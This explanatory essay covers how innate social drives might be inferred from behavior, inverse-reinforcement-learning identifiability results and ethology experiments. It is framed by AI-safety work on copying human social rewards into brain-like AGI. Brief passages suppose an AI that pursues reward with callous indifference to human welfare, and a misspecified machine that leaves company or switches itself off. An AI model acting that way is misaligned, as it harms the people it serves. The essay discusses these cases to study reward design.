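# Inferring innate social drives from behavior, ethology, evolutionary theory and psychiatric conditions

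## What a specification of a social drive would contain, and why people want one

Innate social drives are the inborn part of what makes company, affection and the good opinion of others feel good, and loneliness or contempt feel bad. Developmental psychologists study them by watching infants. Ethologists, who study animal behavior in or near natural conditions, look for the sights and sounds that set off an unlearned response. Evolutionary theorists argue about which drives would have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and psychiatrists and neurologists see patients in whom a drive seems weak or absent. In rodents, neuroscientists have also traced some social drives to particular groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain. The human counterparts of those circuits are largely unmapped, so for now most claims about human social drives have to rest on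 other evidence, such as behavior.

Part of the current interest in specifying these drives precisely comes from AI safety, where some researchers want to give a future AI something like the signals behind human compassion, pride and attachment. To do this, they need a rule for each drive that is exact enough to program, not just a name.

### Reward, innate drives and learned values

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which may be an animal or a computer program, acts, receives a signal that counts as good or bad, and changes its later behavior to get more of the good signals. The rule that turns the agent's situation into that signal is the reward function. In a program it can be very short. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. It gets better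 and better at winning if the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and better and better at losing if the signs are swapped.

An innate drive is the part of the brain's reward function that the genes set. The stock example in animals is the rule that food is good when the body needs it. Food in the mouth of an undernourished child produces reward, but the same food after a large meal produces little or none, so the rule has to depend on the state of the body as well as the taste. A learned value is something an individual comes to want through experience, because an innate drive trained it. For example, a child who has eaten warm bread from a certain bakery comes to like the smell of that street, then the street, and some years later the coins that buy the bread.

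The line between the two is fairly easy to draw for hunger, but it is disputed for social rewards. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 human and animal studies that used the term "social reward" and found no consensus on what makes a reward social. Researchers also disagree about whether such rewards are innate. One view is that infants come to like people because people bring food and shelter, so the value of sociability is entirely learned. Another is that some things, including happy faces and touch, are pleasant from the start. The experiments are also hard to compare, because human studies rely heavily on pictures while animal studies let the subjects meet. Two findings described as "social reward" may therefore concern quite different triggers.

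Byrnes is confident that at least one social drive, the wish to be liked and admired, is innate. One of his reasons is that he would be far more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to hear that an obscure bureaucrat does, even one better placed to help him. This is evidence against the idea that people want admiration only as a calculated means to something else. It is weaker evidence that the wish isn't learned, since a child who got treats and favors along with the approval of prominent people could develop the same preference.

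### The two-part brain

Byrnes's account of where drives sit in the brain depends on a division he describes in *Two subsystems* (2022, revised January 2026), the third post in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In his view it learns from scratch, meaning that genes supply its learning algorithms and rough architecture, but its outputs become useful only with experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains rules that genes specify, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and it sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why a squirrel and a human behave so differently despite having broadly similar learning machinery.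 In his deliberately oversimplified version, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social status.

On this account, each part needs its own senses. A dark patch expanding above a mouse is often a diving bird, and the mouse brainstem appears to contain a detector for such patches that connects directly to the circuit for running away. The visual cortex could not do this job because it learns visual patterns during the animal's life, so genes could not specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent birds.

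All of this is a contested hypothesis. When a reader asked why he thinks the brain runs on reinforcement learning, Byrnes replied that the claim is "definitely controversial" and depends heavily on the definition. The brain does not qualify if the term covers only the algorithms that computer scientists now publish under that name, but the claim is much easier to accept if the term covers anything that obeys the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which actions with satisfying results become more frequent. Many evolutionary psychologists reject learning from scratch and hold that the cortex comes with inborn concepts. The scheme also resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, which stacked a reptilian brain, a limbic system and a neocortex in the order they supposedly evolved. Byrnes admits the resemblance but drops the evolutionary story, because he thinks the earliest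 vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simpler versions of both his subsystems.

Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes the theory sympathetically and offers some biological support for it. He reports that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its species-specific rules there. This is weak evidence, because the same regions also control breathing, body temperature and many other functions that might require specialized cells. Marblestone himself describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

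A description of a drive can still be correct if it gets the anatomy wrong. If some of the reward turned out to come from the amygdala, the rule linking situations to reward would stay the same. The claim about learning from scratch matters more, because it determines how hard it is for an inborn drive to respond to the things people care about.

### Who would use a specification

Byrnes separates two questions about such a brain: how it learns from reward, and what its reward function is. An experimenter can study the first with almost no answer to the second, using one thing that rats like, such as cheese, and one that they dislike, such as an electric shock. Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and practically none that directly address what the reward function is. He sees the same imbalance in computer science,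 and estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be.

The neglected question becomes urgent in a scenario in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Someone has worked out how the human cortex and related areas produce intelligence, and has used the result to build brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. The programmers can give it any reward function they want, but what they have written so far has produced an agent that pursues its reward with callous indifference to human welfare. They ask Byrnes what to write instead. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, and quite possibly only months, so the programmers can't wait for a complete map of the human hypothalamus.

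AI designers might look to human drives because these sometimes produce people who are kind when nothing compels them to be. Byrnes's companion piece *Reward Function Design* (2025) treats them as an apparent existence proof that some reward functions lead to agents that are not ruthless. He would leave out some drives, including bloodlust and status-seeking, and he warns that human drives might produce different behavior in an AI that does not grow up in a human body, in a human culture, at human speed. The two he would most like to adapt are what he calls Sympathy Reward, which is roughly reward from believing that a liked person feels good, and Approval Reward, which is roughly reward from believing that a liked person feels good about oneself. Copying drives selectively requires more scientific knowledge than copying them all, because the designer has to know which drives can be separated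 from which others.

This scenario depends on the field returning to agents for which reward is central, as Byrnes expects. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built on language models, which learn first from a large body of human text and then, increasingly, from reward. Marblestone concedes that if language models prove sufficient, this theory of the brain has little to offer AI safety. The scientific question about humans would still be open.

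### How detailed an answer has to be

A request for "the reward function behind compassion" is ambiguous unless it specifies a level of description. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out the procedure. In the case of hunger, the top-level description is that the brain rewards food according to need. At the middle level, some procedure uses signals about the body's stores to adjust how rewarding a mouthful is. The bottom level describes the cells that carry out this procedure.

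Hunger is also the drive whose underlying mechanism biologists understand best, and Byrnes uses it as his model of an explained drive. A distinct population of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger and making the rest of the brain treat food as rewarding. These neurons also lower fertility, slow growth and dull pain. A researcher who had watched only meals would have missed these last three effects.

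A functional specification describes what a drive responds to, what it outputs and how it changes, without identifying the cells that implement it. It covers Marr's computational level and the parts of his algorithmic level that affect behavior. How much of the algorithm it needs to include depends on the use, because two procedures can produce the same reward in every situation anyone has observed and different rewards in a new one. That difference matters a good deal to someone who plans to run the procedure in a machine whose circumstances no human has ever been in, though it may hardly matter to a psychologist describing ordinary life.

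### The symbol grounding problem

Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025) uses an insult to show why social drives are harder to explain than hunger. An acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks you are stupid, and it stings. To be stung, you had to recognize Rita, understand her sentence, know something about politics and catch the implication. You learned all of those concepts during your lifetime, and they exist in your cortex as unlabeled patterns of activity, in slightly different places than in anyone else's. Yet the circuit that makes contempt hurt is hypothesized to be innate, so it must somehow connect to these learned concepts.

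Marblestone traces the name of this puzzle to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how the abstract symbols in a thinking system connect to things in the world. In Byrnes's version, the question is how a genetically fixed circuit can respond to concepts that each brain learns for itself.

Genes cannot wire the neurons for "Rita thinks I'm stupid" to the circuit for hurt, because those neurons don't acquire that meaning until decades after the genes have set up the circuit. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't solve the problem either. A learning algorithm needs a signal that marks its guesses as right or wrong, and the source of that signal still has to be explained. Byrnes acknowledges another possible response, which is to conclude that no solution exists and give up learning from scratch. He doesn't think this is correct, but readers who believe in inborn social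 concepts will find it more attractive.

Imprinting in geese illustrates what a solution might look like. Soon after hatching, goslings attach themselves to a conspicuous object, normally their mother, and follow it. Byrnes, who stresses that he knows little about geese, sketches a possible mechanism. From 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a crude inborn detector responds to anything roughly mother-like. It must be crude, since goslings will imprint on boots and boxes. Whenever it responds, it sends a training signal to a dedicated predictor, which takes input from the learned visual system and learns to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. After that period, training stops permanently. The gosling then has a signal that is strong when this particular mother is in view. The genes can specify the position of the line carrying that signal, so an inborn rule can attach reward to it. Byrnes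 calls predictors of this sort Thought Assessors.

A reader of the post objected that the gosling's visual representations must keep changing as it learns, so a predictor frozen at 16 hours would gradually stop recognizing what it had learned to detect. Byrnes granted that this might happen. He doubted that letting the predictor retrain itself would help, because without an independent signal to correct it, it might drift until it responded to noise. Rita is a much harder case than a goose. Nobody has suggested a crude detector, like the one that leads a gosling to mistake a boot for its mother, that could pick out condescension in a conversation about politics.

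### Five things to fill in

In the same post, Byrnes describes a social circuit in general terms by its inputs and outputs. The inputs include one's own current feelings, a fast, involuntary echo of what another person seems to be feeling, a measure of how much one likes that person, and simple sensory evidence that a human is present. The outputs include rewards, further feelings and training signals for the predictors. Together with the problem of Rita and the gosling's closing window, this suggests that a usable specification must state five things.

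1. The trigger, meaning the feature of a situation that sets the drive off. It has to be something that the agent can detect. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The first sounds wise and the second foolish, but they are the same rule, since the penalty can only ever follow the lies that come to light.

2. The internal states that modulate the response. Food rewards the hungry. Another person's cheerfulness may please a friend and infuriate someone in the middle of a quarrel with them.

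3. The sign and strength of the reward. Strength is easy to overlook, but drives compete, and a sympathy that lost every contest with hunger or ambition would change very little of what a person does.

4. The tie to learned concepts: how the drive comes to respond to Rita's remark, and also which beings it extends to. In *Notes on technical alignment* Byrnes worries about errors in both directions, an AI that cares as little about people as people do about bacteria, and one that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

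5. How all this changes with age, including when the drive appears and whether some early experience sets it for life, as those three hours do for the gosling.

Physiologists could complete most of these entries for hunger. For the wish to be admired, everyday observation tells us the sign and a little about the modulation (admiration counts for more from people one admires), but almost nothing about the trigger or the tie to learned concepts. Not knowing the trigger is more serious than not knowing the strength, because a programmer with the wrong trigger would be adjusting the strength of some other drive. Once the trigger is right, the programmer could try several strengths and compare the results, since training runs are fast in Byrnes's scenario.

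When a reader asked Byrnes how to reverse-engineer human social instincts, he replied "I don't know!" and then named four kinds of work: armchair theorizing, evaluating existing theories, evaluating existing experimental data, and running new experiments. He expected the useful data to come mainly from neuroscience, with psychology as a possible extra. But the human hypothalamus is too small for ordinary brain imaging to show clearly, while records of what people and animals do are plentiful. Those records show only the combined effects of a drive and a lifetime of learning, however, and whether anyone can infer the drive from them is partly a mathematical question.

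## What behavior can reveal about a reward function in principle

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) computes which reward functions would make an agent's observed behavior a good choice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) suggests using it to teach machines to copy skilled behavior and to find the reward function that a natural system optimizes. The paper also describes IRL's main difficulty, degeneracy, which means that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behavior equally well.

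The theory describes the agent's world by a list of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It also uses a discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much less a reward is worth for each step it is delayed. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. In the simplest version of the problem, the researcher knows all of this and what the agent does in every state, but not the reward function. Developmental psychologists never have this much information, so whatever IRL can't recover here, they can't recover from choices alone either.

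Suppose an infant with a discount factor of 0.9 can move freely between being alone (A) and being with its caregiver (C), and it always goes to the caregiver and stays. By Ng and Russell's theorem, a reward function fits this behavior if, in every state, the infant's action leads to at least as large a discounted total reward as any other action. If the reward depends only on where the infant ends up, this means the reward for C must be at least as large as the reward for A. Rewards of 1 for C and 0 for A satisfy this condition, as do 1,000 and 999, 0 and −1, and 0 and 0.

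A reward function that is zero everywhere gives an agent no reason to prefer any action, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of experiments, however long, can exclude this function. In practice this is a small worry if we assume that some reward drives an infant's crawling, because an infant who didn't care where it was would be very unlikely to crawl to the same person every time. But a reflex could produce the same movement without any reward.

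### Pleasant company or painful separation

A more troublesome ambiguity is what kind of reward the infant gets. One candidate, the company reward, is 1 whenever the infant reaches the caregiver or stays with her, and 0 otherwise. Another, the parting reward, is the company reward plus 0.9·P(next) − P(now), where P is a number assigned to each state (5 for C and 0 for A). When the infant goes from A to C, for example, the parting reward is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 5.5.

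| Move | Company reward | Parting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, goes to caregiver | 1 | 5.5 |
| With caregiver, stays | 1 | 0.5 |
| With caregiver, leaves | 0 | −5 |
| Alone, stays alone | 0 | 0 |

The company reward and the parting reward seem to produce different emotional lives. Under the company reward, contact is steadily pleasant and separation only removes that pleasure. Under the parting reward, contact is mildly pleasant, reunion is very pleasant, and the moment of separation hurts.

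An infant with its caregiver can stay, or it can leave for one step and then come back, which is the best it can do once it has left. Under the company reward, staying yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which adds up to 10. Leaving yields nothing now and the same 10 one step later, so it is worth 9. Under the parting reward, staying yields 0.5 per step, which adds up to 5. Leaving gives −5 immediately, and the reunion and the company that follows are worth 10 when they begin, or 9 now, so leaving is worth −5 + 9 = 4. Under both rewards, staying is worth exactly 1 more than leaving. For an infant who starts out alone, going to the caregiver is worth 10 and waiting a step is worth 9 under both rewards.

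Counting the infant's mistakes doesn't distinguish "contact is pleasant" from "separation hurts" either. Suppose the infant sometimes chooses the worse option, but does so less often when that option is much worse. Its error rate then depends on the gap in reward between the options, which is 1 under both rewards. In the usual model of noisy choice, with the noise also set to 1, the infant would stay with the caregiver about 73 percent of the time under either reward.

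Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the best behavior stays the same if one adds to the reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. The potential can be any function P of the states. Engineers use this method, called potential-based shaping, to give a learning program hints without changing what it eventually does.

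It works because the additions cancel along any path. The infant gains 0.9·P on arriving in a state and loses P for that state one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.9·P. On an endless path, only −P for the starting state remains. Every plan that starts in C therefore loses 5 (10 becomes 5 and 9 becomes 4), so the ranking of the plans cannot change. The potential can also be larger. With P(C) = 10, company itself would give no reward, and the drive would consist entirely of pain at parting (−10) and relief at reunion (+10).

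Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to leave optimal behavior the same without further assumptions about the environment.

### What narrows the set

A researcher can narrow the set by ruling out some kinds of reward in advance. For example, requiring reward to depend only on the current state excludes the parting reward, which depends on where the infant has come from as well as where it is now.

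With this restriction, Amin and Singh show how much an experimenter could learn by controlling where every action leads. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the agent's best and worst states. They then offer each remaining state for certain against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. Suppose an infant likes being with its mother best and being alone least. If it is indifferent between a stranger's company and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the mother and a 30 percent chance of solitude, then its reward for the stranger's company is 70 percent of the way from its reward for solitude to its reward for being with its mother. A designer would then know how strong one social reward is relative to others.

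Amin and Singh also simulated a less powerful experimenter, who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even with the best method, observing the agent in a single maze left an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square. Rearranging the walls helps because it changes the agent's trade-offs. An agent that walks through square y on its way to square x may like y or may just be passing through, and the experimenter can find out by making x much farther away.

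Even the ideal experimenter can recover the reward only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. A reward of 1 for company and 0 for solitude therefore can't be distinguished from 0 for company and −1 for solitude. The infant seeks something good in the first case and avoids something bad in the second, but the two differ only by a constant reward that it receives whatever it does. Restricting rewards to states also assumes part of the answer, because a drive might be triggered by being left, which is a change of state, rather than by being alone.

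Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, let the reward depend on both the state and the action. For an agent that chooses noisily, they derive every reward function that fits a given pattern of behavior:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, λ measures the noise, γ is the discount factor, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The function v gives the total future value of each state. The observer can choose v freely, which leaves one unknown number per state. The infant has two actions in each of two states, so there are four rewards to find. Its behavior gives only two independent numbers, the probability of going to or staying with the caregiver from each state.

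If v is zero and λ is 1, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, points out that this trivial answer fits any observed behavior perfectly. Applied to infants, it explains why they stay with their caregivers only by assuming that they find whatever they usually do rewarding.

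Cao and colleagues show that a second set of observations can resolve this ambiguity. Behavior reflects both the immediate reward of an action and the value of the state it leads to. Comparing two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors separates these quantities, because the agents weigh the future differently. For example, an impatient infant with a discount factor of 0.5 still prefers staying by 1 under the company reward. Under the parting reward it prefers staying by 3, because the pain of leaving is immediate while the joy of reunion comes later and is discounted by half.

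This comparison determines the reward up to an added constant, provided that the agents' actions have sufficiently varied effects. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this condition. With n states, there are 2n unknowns, which are the values that the two agents attach to those states. Each combination of state and action supplies a linear equation, and the matrix of these equations must have rank 2n − 1, so that they determine all but one of the unknowns. The infant's small world passes the test. In real data, small errors in estimating where actions lead can change the rank, so a pass may be misleading.

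Researchers cannot set an infant's discount factor. They could compare patient and impatient children, but they would have to measure patience separately and assume that the children share a reward function.

Changing the environment is more practical, and Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments can also identify the reward. Whether this works for the infant depends on what the reward is tied to. Suppose the caregiver follows whenever the infant crawls away. If the reward depends on the act of crawling away, the infant prefers staying put by 1 under the company reward and by 5.5 under the parting reward, so the observer can tell them apart. If it depends on actual separation, an infant who crawls off with its caregiver close behind is still in company. Both actions are then rewarded equally under either reward, and the observer learns nothing. Potential-based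 shaping of this kind cannot be detected in any environment as long as the discount factor is the same. An infant's distress presumably depends on the separation rather than the crawling, so new environments may be least useful for telling these two rewards apart.

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many agents and environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable if the world contains a variable that changes unaffected by the agent or anything else. For an infant, daylight and age are such variables. The infant's choices can show that it values company more in the dark, but not whether darkness is unpleasant in itself, because the infant can't choose between day and night.

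Researchers often simplify the problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as closeness to the caregiver and the presence of a stranger. Rolland and colleagues confirm that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. For social drives this simplification is risky, because the features are candidate triggers and a model with the wrong ones will still produce weights for them. Rawat and Rust give a similar warning about economic models that fix the reward of one action in each state. If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still mispredict behavior when circumstances change.

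### Crying as evidence

An infant carried away from its caregiver may cry. If crying tracked reward from moment to moment, its timing would help distinguish between reward functions. The parting reward would predict a burst of crying at separation and then calm. A reward of 0 for company and −1 for solitude would predict crying until the caregiver returned, and the company reward would predict no crying. We could then infer even the added constant, which we cannot infer from choices.

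But the link between crying and reward is a hypothesis. Crying tends to bring caregivers back, so infants may repeat it because it works, or it may be an inborn signal that operates separately from reward.

Crying could also track prediction error, the difference between how things turned out and what the infant expected. This equals the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. For an infant who expects to be able to crawl straight back, a forced separation gives 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 under the company reward and −5 + 9 − 5 = −1 under the parting reward. If crying follows prediction error, then it is no better than choices for telling the two rewards apart. Researchers need separate evidence of what crying measures before they can use it to choose between reward functions.

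### Reward, irrationality and belief

The results so far assume that the agent chooses well or errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behavior as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward function into behavior. If the researcher knows neither, any reward function can fit any behavior. An infant who stays with its caregiver may like company and plan well, hate company and always choose the worst option by its own standards, or follow a fixed rule to stay regardless of reward.

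Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the perverse infant, which acts to minimize its reward. Replacing a planner that maximizes reward with one that minimizes it, and also reversing the sign of the reward, leaves the predicted behavior unchanged and makes the explanation hardly any longer. Researchers therefore have to bring in assumptions from elsewhere, for example that people generally do somewhat better than chance at getting what they want.

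That assumption rules out the perverse infant, but not the infant whose planner ignores reward. Innate circuits can produce some behavior directly, such as goosebumps, and they might partly produce clinging to a caregiver in the same way. A designer who mistook an infant's reflexive clinging for reward-seeking would build an agent that looks for clever ways to be held.

Behavior depends on beliefs as well as goals. An infant who stays calm when its caregiver leaves may not mind her absence, or may expect her back in a minute. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that if an observer may attribute any combination of goals and beliefs to a system, every deterministic pattern of behavior is the uniquely best one for some combination. For instance, the observer can always suppose that the system believes acting differently even once would make success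 impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such explanations would often be useful, but the result shows that a perfect fit is no evidence for a goal when the beliefs are free to vary. IRL usually avoids this problem by assuming that the agent knows how its world works.

Irrationality can sometimes make a reward function easier to infer when the observer knows the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random worlds with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. They then tested how well an observer who knew the bias could infer the reward. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than it was for a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias in how people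 weigh gains and losses.

Biases can help an observer infer a reward function, because a rational agent may do the same thing under many different rewards. In one example, a far-sighted driver behaves identically whether or not he likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, which reveals his preference.

In these simulations, an observer who treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignored the person's behavior and kept an initial guess. Getting the type of bias right improved the results, even without its exact strength. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer.

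An inference from behavior to a reward function is only as reliable as the researcher's independent knowledge of the planner. Some of that knowledge could come from the large literature on how animals learn from food and electric shocks. Someone using it to study attachment would have to assume that the brain learns from company in much the same way as it learns from food.

### Watching the learning

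The identifiability theorems describe an agent that has finished learning. Adults come closer to this than infants do, but many of their wants are themselves learned. If researchers applied IRL to someone who has spent years buying bread with coins, they could infer a reward for coins that fits the person's behavior well. To find the innate reward, they have to ask which reward function would have produced this person's wants, in the order they appeared, in a learner with the same experiences.

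How an infant learns can reveal information about its reward function that its behavior after learning does not. Suppose two infants, one with the company reward and one with the parting reward, start with an estimated value of 0 for every action, and each leaves its caregiver once. The infant with the company reward receives 0, as expected, and learns nothing. The infant with the parting reward receives −5 and lowers its estimated value of leaving. The two infants therefore differ after one separation, although they will eventually make the same choices.

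However, this works only if the researcher knows what the infant expected at the start. An infant with the company reward might be born expecting a value of 5 from either action when it is with its caregiver. When it leaves, it receives 0 instead of the expected 5, and it lowers its estimate by as much as the infant with the parting reward did. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, throughout learning, a learner that receives shaping rewards and a learner that has the same potential built into its starting estimates make identical updates from identical experiences. They also choose each action with the same probability under almost all the choice rules common in reinforcement learning. A complete record of learning therefore cannot by itself distinguish an inborn reward from an inborn expectation.

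If Byrnes's hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch is correct, it would help resolve this ambiguity. A brain that begins with no concept of a caregiver cannot begin with high expectations of her in particular, so a very early reaction to separation would have to come from reward or reflex. Researchers who believe in inborn social concepts can't use this argument.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

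A designer may not need to remove all of this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) compares the changes to a reward function that would leave the data the same with the changes that would leave the result of a particular application the same. The ambiguity is harmless for that application if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

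The company reward and the parting reward are interchangeable for a psychologist who wants to predict what the infant will do next week in the same home. They are also interchangeable for a designer whose machine has the infant's discount factor, bases reward on actual changes of state, and trains until its behavior is optimal.

Reward functions that produce the same behavior at one discount factor may produce different behavior at another. Suppose that the designer has fitted the infant's choices with a potential of 20 for C. The reward is 19 for reunion, −1 for each further step of company, −20 for leaving and 0 for staying alone. At a discount factor of 0.9, this reproduces the infant's choices exactly, since remaining in company is worth 1 more than leaving and returning at once. The designer then raises the discount factor to 0.99 so that the machine will plan further ahead. Remaining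 in company now has a total value of −100, while leaving for good has a value of −20, so the machine leaves and never comes back. With the company reward, the same machine would have stayed. A sensible fitting method would probably select a simpler reward function than this one, but the infant's choices don't rule it out.

The added constant can also matter if a machine can switch itself off and being off counts as a reward of 0. A machine that is alone and expects to remain alone would gain by switching itself off if the reward for solitude is −1, but not if it is 0. The infant offers no evidence on this point because it cannot switch itself off.

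Another limit does not depend on rewards. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can feed inputs to a sealed machine and record its outputs. He showed that machines with different internal structures can respond identically to every possible sequence of inputs. A lamp switch with two internal states, on and off, behaves exactly like one with four states that cycles through on, off, on and off. A designer who wants only a functional specification can ignore this difference, because either switch will do. Moore also showed that, whatever finite set of tests the experimenter has run, some other machine would have given the same answers to all of them but would give a different answer to a test that nobody has tried. The designer can less easily ignore this difference, because it affects what the machine does.

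## Animal experiments: finding the trigger without opening the brain

Unlike the observer in the theorems on inverse reinforcement learning, an ethologist can control what the animal chooses between. To find out whether a gull is responding to an egg's size, color or speckling, a researcher can make model eggs that differ in only one of these and see which the gull takes. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded modern ethology in the 1930s, looked for releasers, the features of a stimulus that trigger an unlearned response. A releaser is a candidate for the trigger, the first entry in the specification of a drive. Finding a releaser doesn't establish whether the response has anything to do with reward, and several of the classic experiments leave that open.

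### Measuring an egg in units of size

Herring gulls nest on the ground, and a gull that finds an egg just outside its nest will usually roll it back in with its bill. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, used this habit to measure which features of an egg a gull responds to. According to Ruwet (1999), *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, Baerends and Rudolf Drent's group in Groningen spent twelve breeding seasons on the problem between 1951 and 1974. The group used about two hundred fake eggs, including glass, square and giant ones, according to the University of Groningen.

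In the basic test, the researchers placed two model eggs side by side on the rim of the nest and recorded which one the returning gull rolled in first. One choice shows which egg the gull prefers but not how strongly, so they compared eggs of different colors and patterns with a reference series that differed only in size. If the gull took the test egg, they tried it against a larger reference egg, and if it took the reference egg, they tried a smaller one. When the gull was equally likely to take either, the size of the reference egg gave the value of the test egg. Many gulls also favored one side of the rim, and the researchers could measure this bias by the difference in size needed to overcome it.

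Suppose, to use invented figures, that a gull is indifferent between a speckled egg of normal size and a plain egg 20 percent larger. Speckling is then worth 20 percent in size. If green instead of brown is worth another 10 percent, and the two features contribute separately, a green, speckled egg should match a plain brown egg about 30 percent larger. Baerends and Drent's group found that size, shape, color and speckling did seem to add up this way, which ethologists call heterogeneous summation. Four features with five versions each make 625 different eggs, but if the features add, 16 numbers are enough to rank them all.

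The gulls' preferences did not match their own eggs. They preferred green models to brown ones, although brown is close to the usual color of herring gull eggs, and ranked yellow, blue and red lower. They liked many small, dark speckles on a light background. They generally preferred larger eggs, up to twice the normal length, but showed some extra preference for the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the biggest models. The University of Groningen's popular account, in which gulls care little about color or dots, is therefore too simple.

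Herring gulls preferred a green egg with dense dark speckles, 50% larger than a real one, to their own egg. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Supernormal stimuli are possible because a releaser only has to pick out the right object among the things an animal normally meets. There were no oversized green eggs in the gulls' normal surroundings, so they would not have gained from a rule against them. A designer who copied the gull's rule into a machine that could make its own eggs should expect it to make large green ones.

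The experiments also show that a list of weights can mislead in two ways. The researchers made the standard models to look like real eggs, but the models were less effective, so the list was missing some feature that mattered to the gulls. Also, gulls that had sat on unusual models came to prefer them, unless the models conflicted too strongly with the gulls' existing preferences. The weights measured in an adult gull may therefore partly reflect learning.

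None of this shows that a gull finds a large green egg rewarding. In 1938 Lorenz and Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg. If they took the egg away after the goose had begun to pull, the goose often finished the movement with nothing under its bill, so the egg triggered the movement but wasn't needed to complete it. Evidence of reward would have to come from an experiment in which the animal learned a new action to get the egg.

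### The gull chick and the red spot

A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's beak, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half. In the 1940s Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard models of gull heads, with patches of different colors in different positions, and counted the pecks. The original data, published in 1948, showed more pecks at a black patch than at a red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited*. Textbooks nevertheless often cite this work as proof of an inborn preference for a red patch.

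Tinbergen later blamed his method of showing the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the data to correct for this. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, writes that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and that ten Cate noticed discrepancies between the sheets and the published figures. In a separate essay, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's successive accounts departed further from the data until they described an experiment Tinbergen never carried out.

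Ten Cate and colleagues carried out that experiment, using replicas of the original models. When they repeated Tinbergen's original procedure, the chicks again did not peck most at red. When they showed every model equally often, the chicks pecked most at red, and the ranking of the other models did not change. Showing the red model more often had made the chicks lose more interest in it than in the others. Tinbergen's correction was about right, although he had no experiment to support it at the time. The chicks' response depended on both the color of the patch and how often they had seen it, so an experimenter who controlled only the color would have identified the wrong trigger.

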